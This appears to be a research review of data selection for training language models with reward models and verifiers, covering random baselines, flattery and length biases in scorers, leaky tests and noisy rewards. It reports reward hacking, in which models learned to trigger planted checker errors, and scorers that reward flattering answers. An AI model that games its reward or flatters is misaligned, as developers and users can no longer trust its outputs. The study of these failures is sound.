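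Sampling by score is nearly random when the scores are close together. If one seed has a loss of 0.5 and another has 0.1, the first is only e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as likely to be drawn. Dividing the scores by a small β before sampling, as in Liu and colleagues' acceptance rule, makes the draw more selective. With β = 0.1, the first seed would be e^4, or about 55, times as likely to be drawn. A developer who samples by score should therefore check that the selected examples score higher than the pool, because otherwise the experiment compares two random sets.

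### Very large pools of instruction data

The most thorough use of random controls comes from work on general instruction data. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used two large pools, OpenHermes 2.5 and WildChat. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples, most of them model-generated, from 16 sources. The English part of WildChat has about 440,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT.

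From each pool they selected 10,000 examples with each of six methods and made five random draws of the same size. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on every set for three passes and tested them on reasoning, maths, code, general knowledge and instruction-following. The table gives average scores:

| Pool and model | Five random draws | Six methods, worst to best | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
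| OpenHermes, Qwen2 | 57.0–59.3 | 54.0–59.6 | 59.7 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 | 51.6–54.0 | 47.6–53.5 | 57.2 |
| WildChat, Qwen2 | 58.5–59.6 | 53.8–60.5 | 61.7 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 | 52.8–54.4 | 51.2–54.6 | 54.6 |

Xia and colleagues found no method significantly better than random selection. But their significance test is weak because it pools scores from benchmarks whose typical results range from about 35 to over 80, and such differences between benchmarks can hide a small but consistent gain.

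A method equivalent to random selection would beat all five random draws one time in six, and fall below all five equally often. Six methods, two pools and two models give 24 comparisons, so each result would be expected about 4 times by chance. The methods beat all five draws in 5 comparisons and fell below all five in 10. Several of them therefore seem to be worse than random selection, and the few wins look like luck.

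None of the six scorers was a reward model. Four ranked individual examples by measures such as how much the instruction helped a model predict the response. The other two selected for variety across the whole set, and they generally did better.

Some of the rankings favoured features with little connection to quality. One selected instructions from OpenHermes that averaged only 42 tokens. Another, which placed text higher if a model predicted it poorly, selected simple instructions with long responses. When Xia and colleagues grouped OpenHermes by topic and applied the second ranking within each group, the average score rose from 54.0 to 57.2 for Qwen2 and from 47.6 to 52.5 for Llama 3. Both results were still slightly below the average for random draws.

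Xia and colleagues also selected long examples from each topic group. For Llama 3, this beat the average random draw by 3.2 points on OpenHermes and by 2.2 on WildChat. For Qwen2, it made almost no difference on OpenHermes and was 0.6 points worse on WildChat. A reward model that gives long answers higher scores could therefore beat random selection with one model and not with another, even if its scores did not track quality.

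Each selected set contained at most 2.3% of its pool. The full pool beat the average random draw in all four cases, by 1.2 to 4.2 points, so discarding this much data lowered scores. Only one of the 24 selected sets did at least as well as the full pool, with a margin of 0.01 points.

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with pools of close to 6 million examples and selected sets of up to 2.5 million. Many earlier methods did worse than random selection and got worse as the pool grew. The main exceptions were methods based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. One of them, RDS+, beat the other methods across the selection sizes. Its success shows that random selection can be beaten in a very large pool, although RDS+ isn't a reward model either.

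### Conditions that separate gains from null results

| Study | Scorer | Reward model? | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Atla Selene Mini* | ArmoRM | Yes | Equal subsets, e.g. 20,000 each | Better than random on some datasets, less difference on others |
| Sun and colleagues | Three scores combined | Yes | Top 100, random 500, lowest 500, all 2,312 | Top set best, but with unequal sizes; lowest set worse than random |
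| Li and colleagues, picking images | Trained on captions | Yes | One of 12 images | 6.5 points worse than random |
| Li and colleagues, picking images | Trained on checked images | Yes | One of 12 images | 5.4 points better |
| Li and colleagues, preference training | Trained on altered captions | Yes | 2,000 selected pairs, 1,999 random | No clear difference |
| Li and colleagues, training reward models | CLIP | No | Top, random and bottom quarters | No clear difference |
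| Kessler and colleagues | Skywork, on the student's answers | Yes | 1,000 seeds per round | Slightly better than the student's loss on logic puzzles, worse than random on the Game of 24 |
| Kessler and colleagues | Student's loss | No | 1,000 seeds per round | Best method overall |
| Xia and colleagues | Six methods | No | 10,000 selected, five random draws | No reliable gain; 10 of 24 sets below every random draw |
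| *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* | Embeddings (RDS+) | No | Up to 2.5 million from close to 6 million | Best method; many others worse than random |

These studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but a few conditions recur. The clearest is whether the reward model learned to recognise the kind of mistake found in the pool. Li and colleagues' best reward models were trained on successes and failures like those they later chose between, while the one that did worse than chance was trained on a different kind of data. The Skywork model's failure on the Game of 24 fits this pattern. A developer can check this before training by labelling a few hundred examples from the pool and comparing the reward model's picks with random ones.

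The pool also needs to contain enough bad examples for selection to remove. Atla filtered datasets that it expected to be uneven in quality, and even then the benefit varied. When a pool has already been filtered, as in *CRAFT*, fewer bad examples remain for a second ranking to remove.

Strict selection from a very mixed pool seems to be the hardest case. When a method keeps 1% of a million examples from many sources, even a mild preference for one format or topic can fill the training set with it. Random selection avoids this because it roughly preserves the pool's mixture. Xia and colleagues didn't test any reward models, so the results for those might be different. But pooled top-K selection with a reward model carries the same risk, and ranking within topics is a precaution that takes little extra work.

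Some null results, such as the one from Li and colleagues' preference training, may come from training that changed the model too little for any difference to show.

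## What systematic reward-model errors do to a top-ranked subset

Two of the reward models that Li and colleagues tested, one on images and one on captions, selected worse subsets than a random draw. Random error alone would not cause this, but systematic error can because the top-ranked subset favors whatever the reward model overrates.

### How an overrated trait fills the selected set

Suppose 20% of the responses in a pool open by complimenting the user, and the compliment is unrelated to the quality of the rest of the response. Scores for the other 80% are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The compliment adds 1 to the score, so scores for the flattering responses are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation.

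To keep the top 10%, the developer needs a cut-off t with a tenth of the pool above it:

$$0.8\,[1-\Phi(t)] + 0.2\,[1-\Phi(t-1)] = 0.1$$

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The cut-off is 1.59, and 5.6% of the plain responses and 27.7% of the flattering ones score above it. Flattering responses therefore make up 0.2 × 0.277 / 0.1, or 55%, of the selected 10%. In the top 1%, where the cut-off is 2.77, their share is 77%. Random selection leaves their share at about 20%.

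The share of flattering responses keeps rising because the ratio between the two curves grows with the score. At a score of s, the curve for flattering responses is e^(s − 0.5) times as high as the other. At 0.5 the two are equal, so one response in five is flattering, as in the pool. At 3 the ratio is about 12, which raises the odds that a response is flattering from one to four in the pool to three to one.

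If a reward model instead added 1 point to a random fifth of the pool, the top 10% would contain just as many overrated responses and its average quality would be just as low. But those responses would share no trait for a fine-tuned model to learn. A model fine-tuned on the set biased toward flattery would learn to flatter in roughly 55% of its answers. At a low temperature, where it nearly always writes the most likely words, it could flatter almost every time.

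Selecting the highest-scored response to each prompt still favors features that the reward model overrates, such as compliments. If compliments appear at random in a fifth of the responses, the highest-scored of eight contains one about 47% of the time. Per-prompt selection does cancel a bias that raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, such as a preference for certain topics, because it doesn't change their ranking.

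### When top-K becomes worse than random-K

A harmless trait costs surprisingly little. With a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, the top 10% would gain 0.88 standard deviations of quality without the bias, and it still gains 0.78 with it. Top-K selection becomes worse than random selection only if the trait itself does enough harm. If the trait lowers an example's value by c standard deviations of quality, the advantage over a random set is

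$$\text{gain apart from the trait} - c \times (\text{trait's share} - 0.2)$$

| Retention rate | Trait's share | Advantage if c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.78 | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| 1% | 77% | 1.19 | 0.61 | −0.25 |
| 0.1% | 88% | 1.52 | 0.84 | −0.18 |

A flaw with a c of 2.5 is severe enough to turn one of the best responses in the pool into an average one. When the reward model is less accurate, a smaller flaw is enough to make top-ranked selection worse than random selection. At a retention rate of 10%, the break-even value of c is 2.2 with a correlation of 0.5 but only 0.9 with a correlation of 0.2. The table may understate the damage because it averages over examples. A flaw that most of the examples share acts as a bias in the earlier break-even formula, and more data does not reduce that bias.

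Generating more candidates doesn't reduce the trait's share of the selected set. A developer who selects 1,000 examples from 100,000 candidates instead of 10,000 keeps 1% instead of 10%, which raises the trait's share from 55% to 77%. If the trait is mild, the gain in other quality still makes the stricter selection worthwhile. If c is 2.5, the selected set falls further behind a random one. The slight recovery in the last row happens because the share can't rise much further, while other quality still can. Keeping 10% of the larger pool gives ten times as many examples, but 55% of them still have the trait.

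### Biases measured in real scorers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how four open reward models respond to five such traits. They had GPT-4o rewrite each response to strengthen one trait, such as length, and then rewrite the result to weaken it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so both versions carried the same traces of rewriting. The reward models scored both versions, and people chose between them in 100 pairs per trait.

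| Trait | Reward models prefer the stronger version | People prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| List format | 89.5% | About the same |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

With 100 pairs, the human figures have a standard error of up to about five points, so the gaps for length and jargon are much larger than chance would explain. The reward models also scored the vaguer of two answers higher about 61% of the time, and on more than half of those pairs their ranking differed from that of the human majority.

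These gaps affect selection differently. A reward model that prefers jargon 47.5% of the time is nearly neutral about it, so a top-K set would contain about as much jargon as a random one, even though people dislike it. Length is a worse problem because the reward models favour what most people reject. Lists would probably become the most overrepresented. People liked them too, so each choice looks right by itself, but a chatbot trained on a thousand lists may well use one where a sentence would do.

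The percentages measure how often a reward model prefers a trait, but not by how much. To use a real bias in the worked example, a developer would need to divide the average score difference between the two versions by the standard deviation of scores in the pool.

Some of these biases probably come from the preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Across all five traits, the correlation with preference averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, which suggests that training exaggerates weak patterns in the data.

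Whether filtering favors flattery depends on the kind of scorer. In the test, the judging models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked the more agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time. People picked it about half the time, and the reward models somewhat less often than that. A developer who filtered with one of those judges would therefore collect flattering answers, while one who used the reward models probably would not. All three judges are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

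Human raters can also favor flattery, so their ratings are not a fully reliable check on it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of what human annotators prefer. It also warns that correcting a reward model for length alone can shift its bias toward flattery or confident wording.

Reward models can also be biased toward short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested recent reward models that AllenAI and Skywork had trained to have no length bias, and found signs of overcorrection. A top-K set selected with an overcorrected model could contain too many short answers, so a developer has to measure the bias to know its direction.

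### Wrong answers that pass

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a wrong example, which is a false acceptance, or reject a right one, which is a false rejection. Suppose that a share a of the pool is correct, and that the verifier accepts a share T of the correct examples and a share F of the wrong ones. The correct share of the kept set is then

$$\frac{aT}{aT + (1-a)F}$$

Even a poor verifier usually beats random selection, because it only has to accept correct solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones. But most of the solutions it keeps can still be wrong. If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time and the verifier accepts every correct solution and 2% of the wrong ones, about two thirds of the accepted solutions are wrong. More attempts would produce more accepted solutions, but the same proportion would be wrong.

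Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied false acceptances in a test suite that developers use for training. The suite comes from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later project added about a hundred tests per problem, and these catch many wrong programs that pass the original ones. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using either the original tests or the extra tests as the reward, with five seeds for each.

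About 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the extra ones. On problems where an audit before training had found leaks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. Some of the extra tests were faulty, so a failure didn't always mean the program was wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 cases and found that 48% of the programs were definitely wrong.

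The share of false acceptances was already at its long-run level when training began and didn't grow, which suggests that the model didn't learn to exploit the weak tests. Zhang then sampled programs from three untrained models and applied the same tests. On 9 of the 11 most persistent leaks, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these accepted programs as it was after training. Zhang labels this finding exploratory, but it fits well with selection, in which the weak tests accept errors the models were already making.

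The harm was small. On problems outside the training set, the model trained with the extra tests did only 0.20 points better, with an upper bound of 0.75. Zhang points out that this result is reassuring only for small models and short training runs.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous in reinforcement learning. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a perfect checker for decimal arithmetic. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with that word, and its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with the perfect checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing "python", the model began writing code with an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

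The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. Some errors that were very rare at first still caused a collapse because the model learned to produce them. Zhang's models did not do this, probably because the leaks differed from problem to problem, so no single trick worked on every problem the way the planted words worked on every question.

Selecting once from a pool fixed before scoring creates no such feedback. If 1% of the pool is wrong answers containing "python", a pass/fail filter can let through at most that 1%. If half the answers in the pool are correct, these wrong answers would make up about 2% of the kept set. A reward model could still rank them at the top, as in the flattery example, and repeating the selection over several rounds could restore some of the feedback.

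### Right answers that fail

False rejections add no bad examples to the training set, and if they are random, they only make it smaller. But when they are concentrated on one kind of example, that kind can almost disappear. If the trait in the flattery case subtracted 1 from the score instead of adding 1, its share would fall from 20% of the pool to 3% of the top 10% and about 1% of the top 1%.

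In code, the problems wrongly filtered out are often the hard ones. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) had a strong model write programming problems, solutions and tests, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions that passed the tests. Most of the comparisons used 70,000 synthetic examples per training set. The data was selected only once, so the results apply directly here.

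Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one raised average accuracy by 3 points. Requiring three or four lowered it again and left fewer hard problems in the kept set. To see why, Gureja and colleagues had programmers write tests for 300 solutions. Of the solutions that had failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. The junior programmers' tests may have missed some errors too, but they agreed fairly well with tests by senior programmers, while the model's tests hardly agreed with the human ones.

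Keeping solutions that passed only 60% to 80% of the tests generally worked better than requiring them to pass every test, but the effect depended on the tests. On a difficult benchmark, relaxing the requirement raised the score by about a point with tests aimed at edge cases and lowered it by half a point with basic ones.

Two further comparisons suggest how much false rejections hurt training. On the same problems, training on solutions that passed scored 3 points higher than training on solutions that failed. With dataset size held fixed, a mixture with more hard problems scored 6 points higher than one with more easy problems, even though the harder mixture's solutions had to pass only 60% of the tests. These are separate experiments, but together they suggest that a strict filter may do more harm by removing hard problems than good by removing wrong solutions. That could also explain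 a result Gureja and colleagues cite, in which filtering with model-written tests did no better than using the unfiltered data.

Faulty tests can also make a problem look hard when it isn't. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks from GitHub. Each task gives the agent a description of a problem and rewards it if its fix passes hidden tests. Two AI models looked for tests that required something the description never mentioned, and a suspected error counted only if the tests rejected a reasonable alternative fix.

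Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had a test that rejects correct fixes. In the sample used for training, the figure was 74% for tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, and 20% for tasks it sometimes solved. In one case, the description asked for a warning without giving the wording, but the test required the exact sentence from the original fix. In another, adding one sentence to the description raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

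This complicates the earlier advice to generate more responses to hard prompts. Tong and colleagues used maths problems with answer keys, and more attempts often produced a correct solution. But if a test requires wording that the agent can't know, more attempts mostly waste computing. Developers should therefore check the tests for some of the prompts with no accepted response before generating more responses.

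Zhang and colleagues also trained the model with reinforcement learning on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Scores on two benchmarks were 2.4 and 2.7 points higher with the audited tasks, averaged over three seeds, although individual runs overlapped. Replacing only the never-solved tasks did not produce this gain, because those tasks rarely produce a reward and so have little effect on training. The harm comes from tasks where some correct fixes pass and others fail, because the model learns to avoid the ones that fail.

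Supervised fine-tuning would suffer less from this, because it leaves out the rejected fixes without training the model to avoid them. The kept fixes would also be correct, though they might follow arbitrary details of the original fixes.

The audit also found that about a quarter of the distinct fixes that passed were wrong. Adding tests that caught a quarter of these wrong fixes made no detectable difference to the trained model. The new tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks, so this doesn't show that false acceptances are harmless.

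### The dispute over noisy rewards

Two papers from 2026 appear to contradict each other about how much error training can tolerate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found little loss from flipping up to 20% of the verdicts. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found large losses from wrong answer keys. They studied different errors at different rates:

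| Study | Error | Rate | Loss compared with clean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Random flips on Python problems, redrawn each time | 5–20% | Under 1 point |
| Plesner and colleagues | The same | 30% | About 2 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Fixed wrong answers to maths problems | 10% | 1.5% |
| Zhu and Kang | The same | 100% | 8–10% |
| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in database queries | 62% | 5–12% |

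At low flip rates, the results are close. The interval for the 20% flips runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a larger loss than the average is possible.

The flips do little harm because they average out. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at one problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the main experiment, Plesner and colleagues flipped the verdicts of a whole group at once, which turns each attempt's advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

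$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At p = 0.2, the signal is 60% as strong but still points in the right direction. Other errors did more damage. Flipping individual attempts or test results at a rate of 10% lowered the best score from 0.900 to about 0.86, and using a small judging model as the verifier lowered it to 0.704. These comparisons rest on one or two runs each, but they suggest that whole-group flips are unusually mild errors.

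A wrong answer key is the same on every pass through the data, so its errors don't average out. Zhu and Kang took their wrong maths answers from the model they were training, so the model was rewarded for repeating its own mistakes. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Zhu and Kang also found that at least 16% of the answers labelled wrong in an earlier dataset were right, which helps to explain why some previous studies had found noise harmless.

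The discussion above concerns reinforcement learning, where the model keeps producing new attempts and the verifier keeps scoring them. In one-off selection, the verifier scores each example only once, so even a random mistake is permanent. The mistakes still share no pattern, and the formula for the kept set gives their effect. If 20% of verdicts are flipped at random and half the pool is correct, 80% of the kept set is correct. If only 10% of the pool is correct, 31% of the kept set is correct, which is much better than the 10% expected from random selection but still leaves most of the kept examples wrong.

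Egashira and colleagues describe theoretical work by Rad and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with random verifier errors can eventually succeed as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. One-off selection must meet the same condition to beat a random set, but it can't correct the remaining mistakes afterward.

The effects of wrong answer keys probably vary more in one-off selection, depending on the error. If the key contains a mistake the model often makes, every accepted solution to that problem will repeat it. If the key contains a random number, almost no solution will match, and the problem drops out of the training set. Training on random answers reduced the model's accuracy below its starting point in Zhu and Kang's experiment, but a filter with the same faulty key would mostly just discard those problems.

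### Errors that do no harm

Some scoring errors make no difference, and a few can even speed up reinforcement learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove this for a simplified model with a single prompt. In the simplest case, training pushes each answer's probability up or down in proportion to

$$\text{current probability} \times (\text{reward} - \text{average reward})$$

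Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer worth 0.5 with probability 0.6, an excellent answer worth 1 with probability 0.01, and otherwise an answer worth 0. The average reward is 0.31. The upward push on an answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.0069 for the excellent one, so training mostly makes the mediocre answer more likely. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.01. The mediocre answer then loses probability, and the push on the excellent one rises to 0.0099.

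This benefit largely disappears in top-K selection. If the pool contains enough excellent answers and the reward model ranks them first, the developer keeps them no matter how common the mediocre ones are. The error would help with a pass/fail filter that otherwise accepts both, because without the error the mediocre answers would outnumber the excellent ones in the training set.

Errors on answers that already score below average are usually harmless in the theory of Shang and colleagues. Selection is similar, in that an error affects a top-K set only if it moves an example across the cut-off. A reward model can rank the bottom half of the pool in the wrong order without changing the top 10%, although these errors would lower its score on a benchmark that counts every wrong comparison equally.

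Their other harmless case, errors on answers the model almost never gives, carries over less well to top-K selection. Such answers have little influence on a training run that weights each answer by its probability. But top-K selection uses only the ranking, so a few of them with huge undeserved scores can fill a very strict selection, as in the earlier example of large errors.

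## Reducing the damage from reward-model errors

Reward-model errors are easier to catch when a developer selects once from a fixed pool than in reinforcement learning, because the developer can read the selected examples before training on them. The first step is to audit both the examples the filter kept and those it discarded.

### Auditing a sample

In an audit, people label random samples of the kept and rejected examples as correct or wrong, without seeing the scores. Precision is the share of kept examples that are correct. Recall is the share of correct examples that the filter keeps, and specificity is the share of wrong ones that it rejects.

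Lee, Rumsey and colleagues (2026), in *FALCON*, give these figures for synthetic text-to-SQL data, in which each example pairs an English question with a database query that should answer it. A small trained model scores how well the two match, and the filter keeps pairs that score at least 0.6. On 181 pairs with human labels, 84% of them correct, the filter kept 92.81% of the correct pairs and rejected 71% of the wrong ones. Those percentages fit the following counts:

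| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 142 | 11 | 153 |
| Wrong | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 150 | 31 | 181 |

The error rate in the kept set is 8/150, or 5.3%. Lee and colleagues report a fall from 16% to 4%, and the 4% matches 8/181, or 4.4%. They apparently divided by all 181 pairs, including the 31 that the filter discarded. The difference is small here because the filter keeps most of the pool. If it kept only 10%, the same mistake would make the error rate look like a tenth of its true value.

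Eight wrong pairs are also too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. Lee and colleagues show each filter at its best threshold, which probably flatters the results a little. The same calculation for the other filters they tested gives:

| Filter | Correct pairs kept | Wrong pairs kept | Error rate in the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 153 | 28 | 15.5% |
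| *FALCON*'s trained scorer | 142 | 8 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3-70B as a judge | 146 | 20 | 12.0% |
| Llama-70B has to reproduce the query | 15 | 2 | 11.8% |
| Fine-tuned generator has to reproduce the query | 6 | 0 | 0% |

Lee and colleagues compare the filters mainly by F1, which combines precision and recall. Keeping every pair would give an F1 of 91.6, slightly above the judge's 91.5 and close to the trained scorer's 93.7. When most of the pool is already correct, the error rate in the kept set is much more informative than F1.

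An audit also has to include enough rejected examples. For *RARE* (2026), a benchmark for document retrieval, eight researchers judged 60 items each, half of which a language-model filter had passed. In one of the two filtering stages, they found 8 bad items among the 120 that passed and 69 among the 120 that failed. *RARE* therefore credits the filter with catching 89.6% of bad items (69 of 77), but that figure holds for the whole pool only if the filter passes half of it. If the filter passes 90%, bad items that pass make up 6.0% of the pool and bad items that fail make up 5.75%, so it catches only 49% of bad items. The developer has to weight the passed and failed items in the sample by their shares of the pool.

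Planting errors is cheaper than hand-labelling. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) starts from reviews with human labels, reverses some labels, adds false ones, and tests whether the filter detects the changes. The labels the filter accepted matched the human labels 88% of the time. Natural errors may be harder to detect than planted ones, so some hand-labelling is still necessary.

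Examining the errors can also reveal a simple fix. *X-Coder* (2026) checked 150 synthetic programming tasks by hand and found wrong test results in 12.7% of them. In 94% of those cases, the cause was tests with an empty expected output, and one extra rule was enough to reject them.

If a filter has several stages, the developer should audit each one separately. *PADMÉ* (2026) filters preference pairs with two judging models in turn. Human raters agreed with the synthetic label on 14 of the 36 pairs that the first judge rejected, but on 8 of the 10 (80%) that the second rejected. Agreement on the kept pairs was similar, at 84.6%, so the second judge may have been discarding good data, though ten pairs are too few to be sure.

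### Comparing the kept set with the pool

A filter can have high precision and still fill the training set with one kind of example. To check for this, the developer computes the same statistics for the kept set and the pool, such as median length, the share of responses with lists and the number of examples per topic. This takes little work because it needs no human labels.

In *FALCON*, filtering left average query complexity about the same for two of the four generating models, lowered it from 0.43 to 0.39 for one and raised it from 0.41 to 0.45 for the other. An average can stay the same while a small group disappears, so counts by group are more useful. The group labels need checking too, a problem that *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) raises for a filter that may remove images of people in rare poses. If a model assigns the pose labels, it may make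 the most mistakes on the unusual images that the filter rejects.

A set that passes its audit doesn't necessarily train a better model. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, selected sets of 64 synthetic examples for text classification in four African languages. A judging model accepted 90% of the labels in the cleanest sets and 77% in sets chosen without ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, classifiers trained on the cleanest sets scored 0.163, and those trained on the unranked sets scored 0.167. With such weak classifiers and only one seed, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

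Performance on held-out tasks is therefore still the final test. In the SWE-Gym audit by Zhang and colleagues, training on a filtered set of the original tasks produced the highest reward during training, but on held-out tasks it gave no better results on average than training on the unfiltered set.

### Selection rules that rely less on top scores

If the audit finds a bias, the cheapest remedy is to change the selection rule and keep the same scores. The flattery example, in which 20% of responses open with an overrated compliment, shows what different rules do. The last three columns give the advantage over a random set of the same size, in standard deviations of quality, if a compliment lowers an example's value by c:

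| Rule | Share with a compliment | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 10% | 55% | 0.78 | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| Drop only the worst 10% | 22% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Half from the top 10%, half random | 38% | 0.39 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| Top 10% of each group separately | 20% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Dropping only the worst examples is safe but gains little in this model. It can gain more in practice, because the lowest-scored examples are often badly broken. He and colleagues trained web agents and got most of the improvement from removing the lowest-graded steps.

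Mixing in random examples halves both the benefit and the harm of selection, so on average the mixed set is never better than both a pure top-K set and a random one. Mixing can still make sense as a hedge when the developer doesn't know which of the two is better. It may also help when the trained model nearly always gives its most likely answer, because such a model may copy what most of its examples do. It would then usually flatter if 55% of its examples did, but usually not if only 38% did.

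Ranking each group separately works best against a reward model's bias, but the developer has to know which trait causes the bias and be able to detect it. For length, the developer sorts the pool into length bands and keeps the same top-ranked share of each. The selectors that Ha Xuan and colleagues compared had similar limits. They kept the mix of labels within 10% of a target and took at most three examples from any one source.

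Matching can also remove useful information. If long answers to some prompts really are better, taking equal shares from every length band discards good examples. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski saw a similar loss when they subtracted prompt offsets that turned out to be meaningful.

### Adding random or low-scored responses

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, found that a mixture beat the top responses alone. They trained a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model with PPO, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. For each prompt, they ranked several responses by reward and used only some of them in training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on three coding benchmarks:

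| Responses used | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| All | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| Top only | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| Top and random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| Top and bottom | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |
| Top only, supervised (RAFT) | 76.9 | 71.3 | 17.8 |

Training on only the top responses was clearly worse than training on all of them. It is less certain that the two mixtures were better than the full set, because HumanEval and LeetCode have only about 160 problems each and every score is the best of five checkpoints.

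The result doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, which would teach the model to reproduce the poor responses that PPO uses for contrast. Random responses would at least add variety, but would also lower average quality. RAFT did slightly better than the starting model, but without a run on random responses, the ranking's contribution is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest a check before training. They group responses with similar rewards and compute R², the share of the variation in correctness between groups that the reward explains. R² was 0.95 for top and bottom, 0.92 for top and random, and 0.45 for top only. But R² tends to fall when the rewards are similar, even if the rewards are accurate. For supervised fine-tuning, the developer would learn more from the share of correct responses in the selected set.

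### Choosing the rejected response

DPO requires a rejected response as well as a chosen one, and developers usually reject the lowest-scored response to the same prompt. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried this with four models in *Finding the Sweet Spot* and found that performance levelled off or fell as they increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200.

They then compared 21 ways of pairing responses from seven positions in each prompt's score distribution. The best rejected response usually scored about two standard deviations below the prompt's mean. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing it with a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Responses with similar scores also made poor pairs. Raising the rejected response to one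 standard deviation above the mean lowered the win rate to 34.6%.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of 200 responses averages 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. A response that bad is probably easy to recognise, so the model learns little from avoiding it. The training loss supports this explanation, since it was lowest when the highest-scoring response was paired with the lowest-scoring one, even though those pairs did not produce the best models.

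Xiao and colleagues recommend a simple approximation that uses the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the rejected one and the highest-scoring of all responses as the chosen one. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so avoiding the extreme may matter more than hitting exactly two standard deviations. With 400 responses per prompt, this rule reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for highest-lowest pairs. But an earlier paper had reached 48.2% with ordinary pairs from five responses, so generating 80 times as many gained about one point.

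### Filtering prompts by their worst response

A low score can also mean that the prompt is bad. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, generated 64 responses to each of 20,000 user prompts, scored them with ArmoRM and paired the highest with the lowest. They kept a prompt only if its lowest-scored response had an above-median score and above-median length, and the gap between the two scores was below the median. This left 4,538 prompts. After DPO, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct scored as follows:

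| Prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Kept by a judge that reads only the prompt | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Kept by the R.I.P. rules | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

Training on the filtered prompts also worked better than training on the same number of unfiltered ones at every set size Yu and colleagues tried, so the gain comes from which prompts they kept. As judged by two models, filtering cut the share of low-quality prompts from 22.9% to 8.9%.

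Yu and colleagues preferred prompts with small gaps, while Xiao and colleagues found that small gaps made poor pairs. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Yu and colleagues compared different prompts and Xiao and colleagues compared pairs within a single prompt. Both methods avoid training on extremely bad responses.

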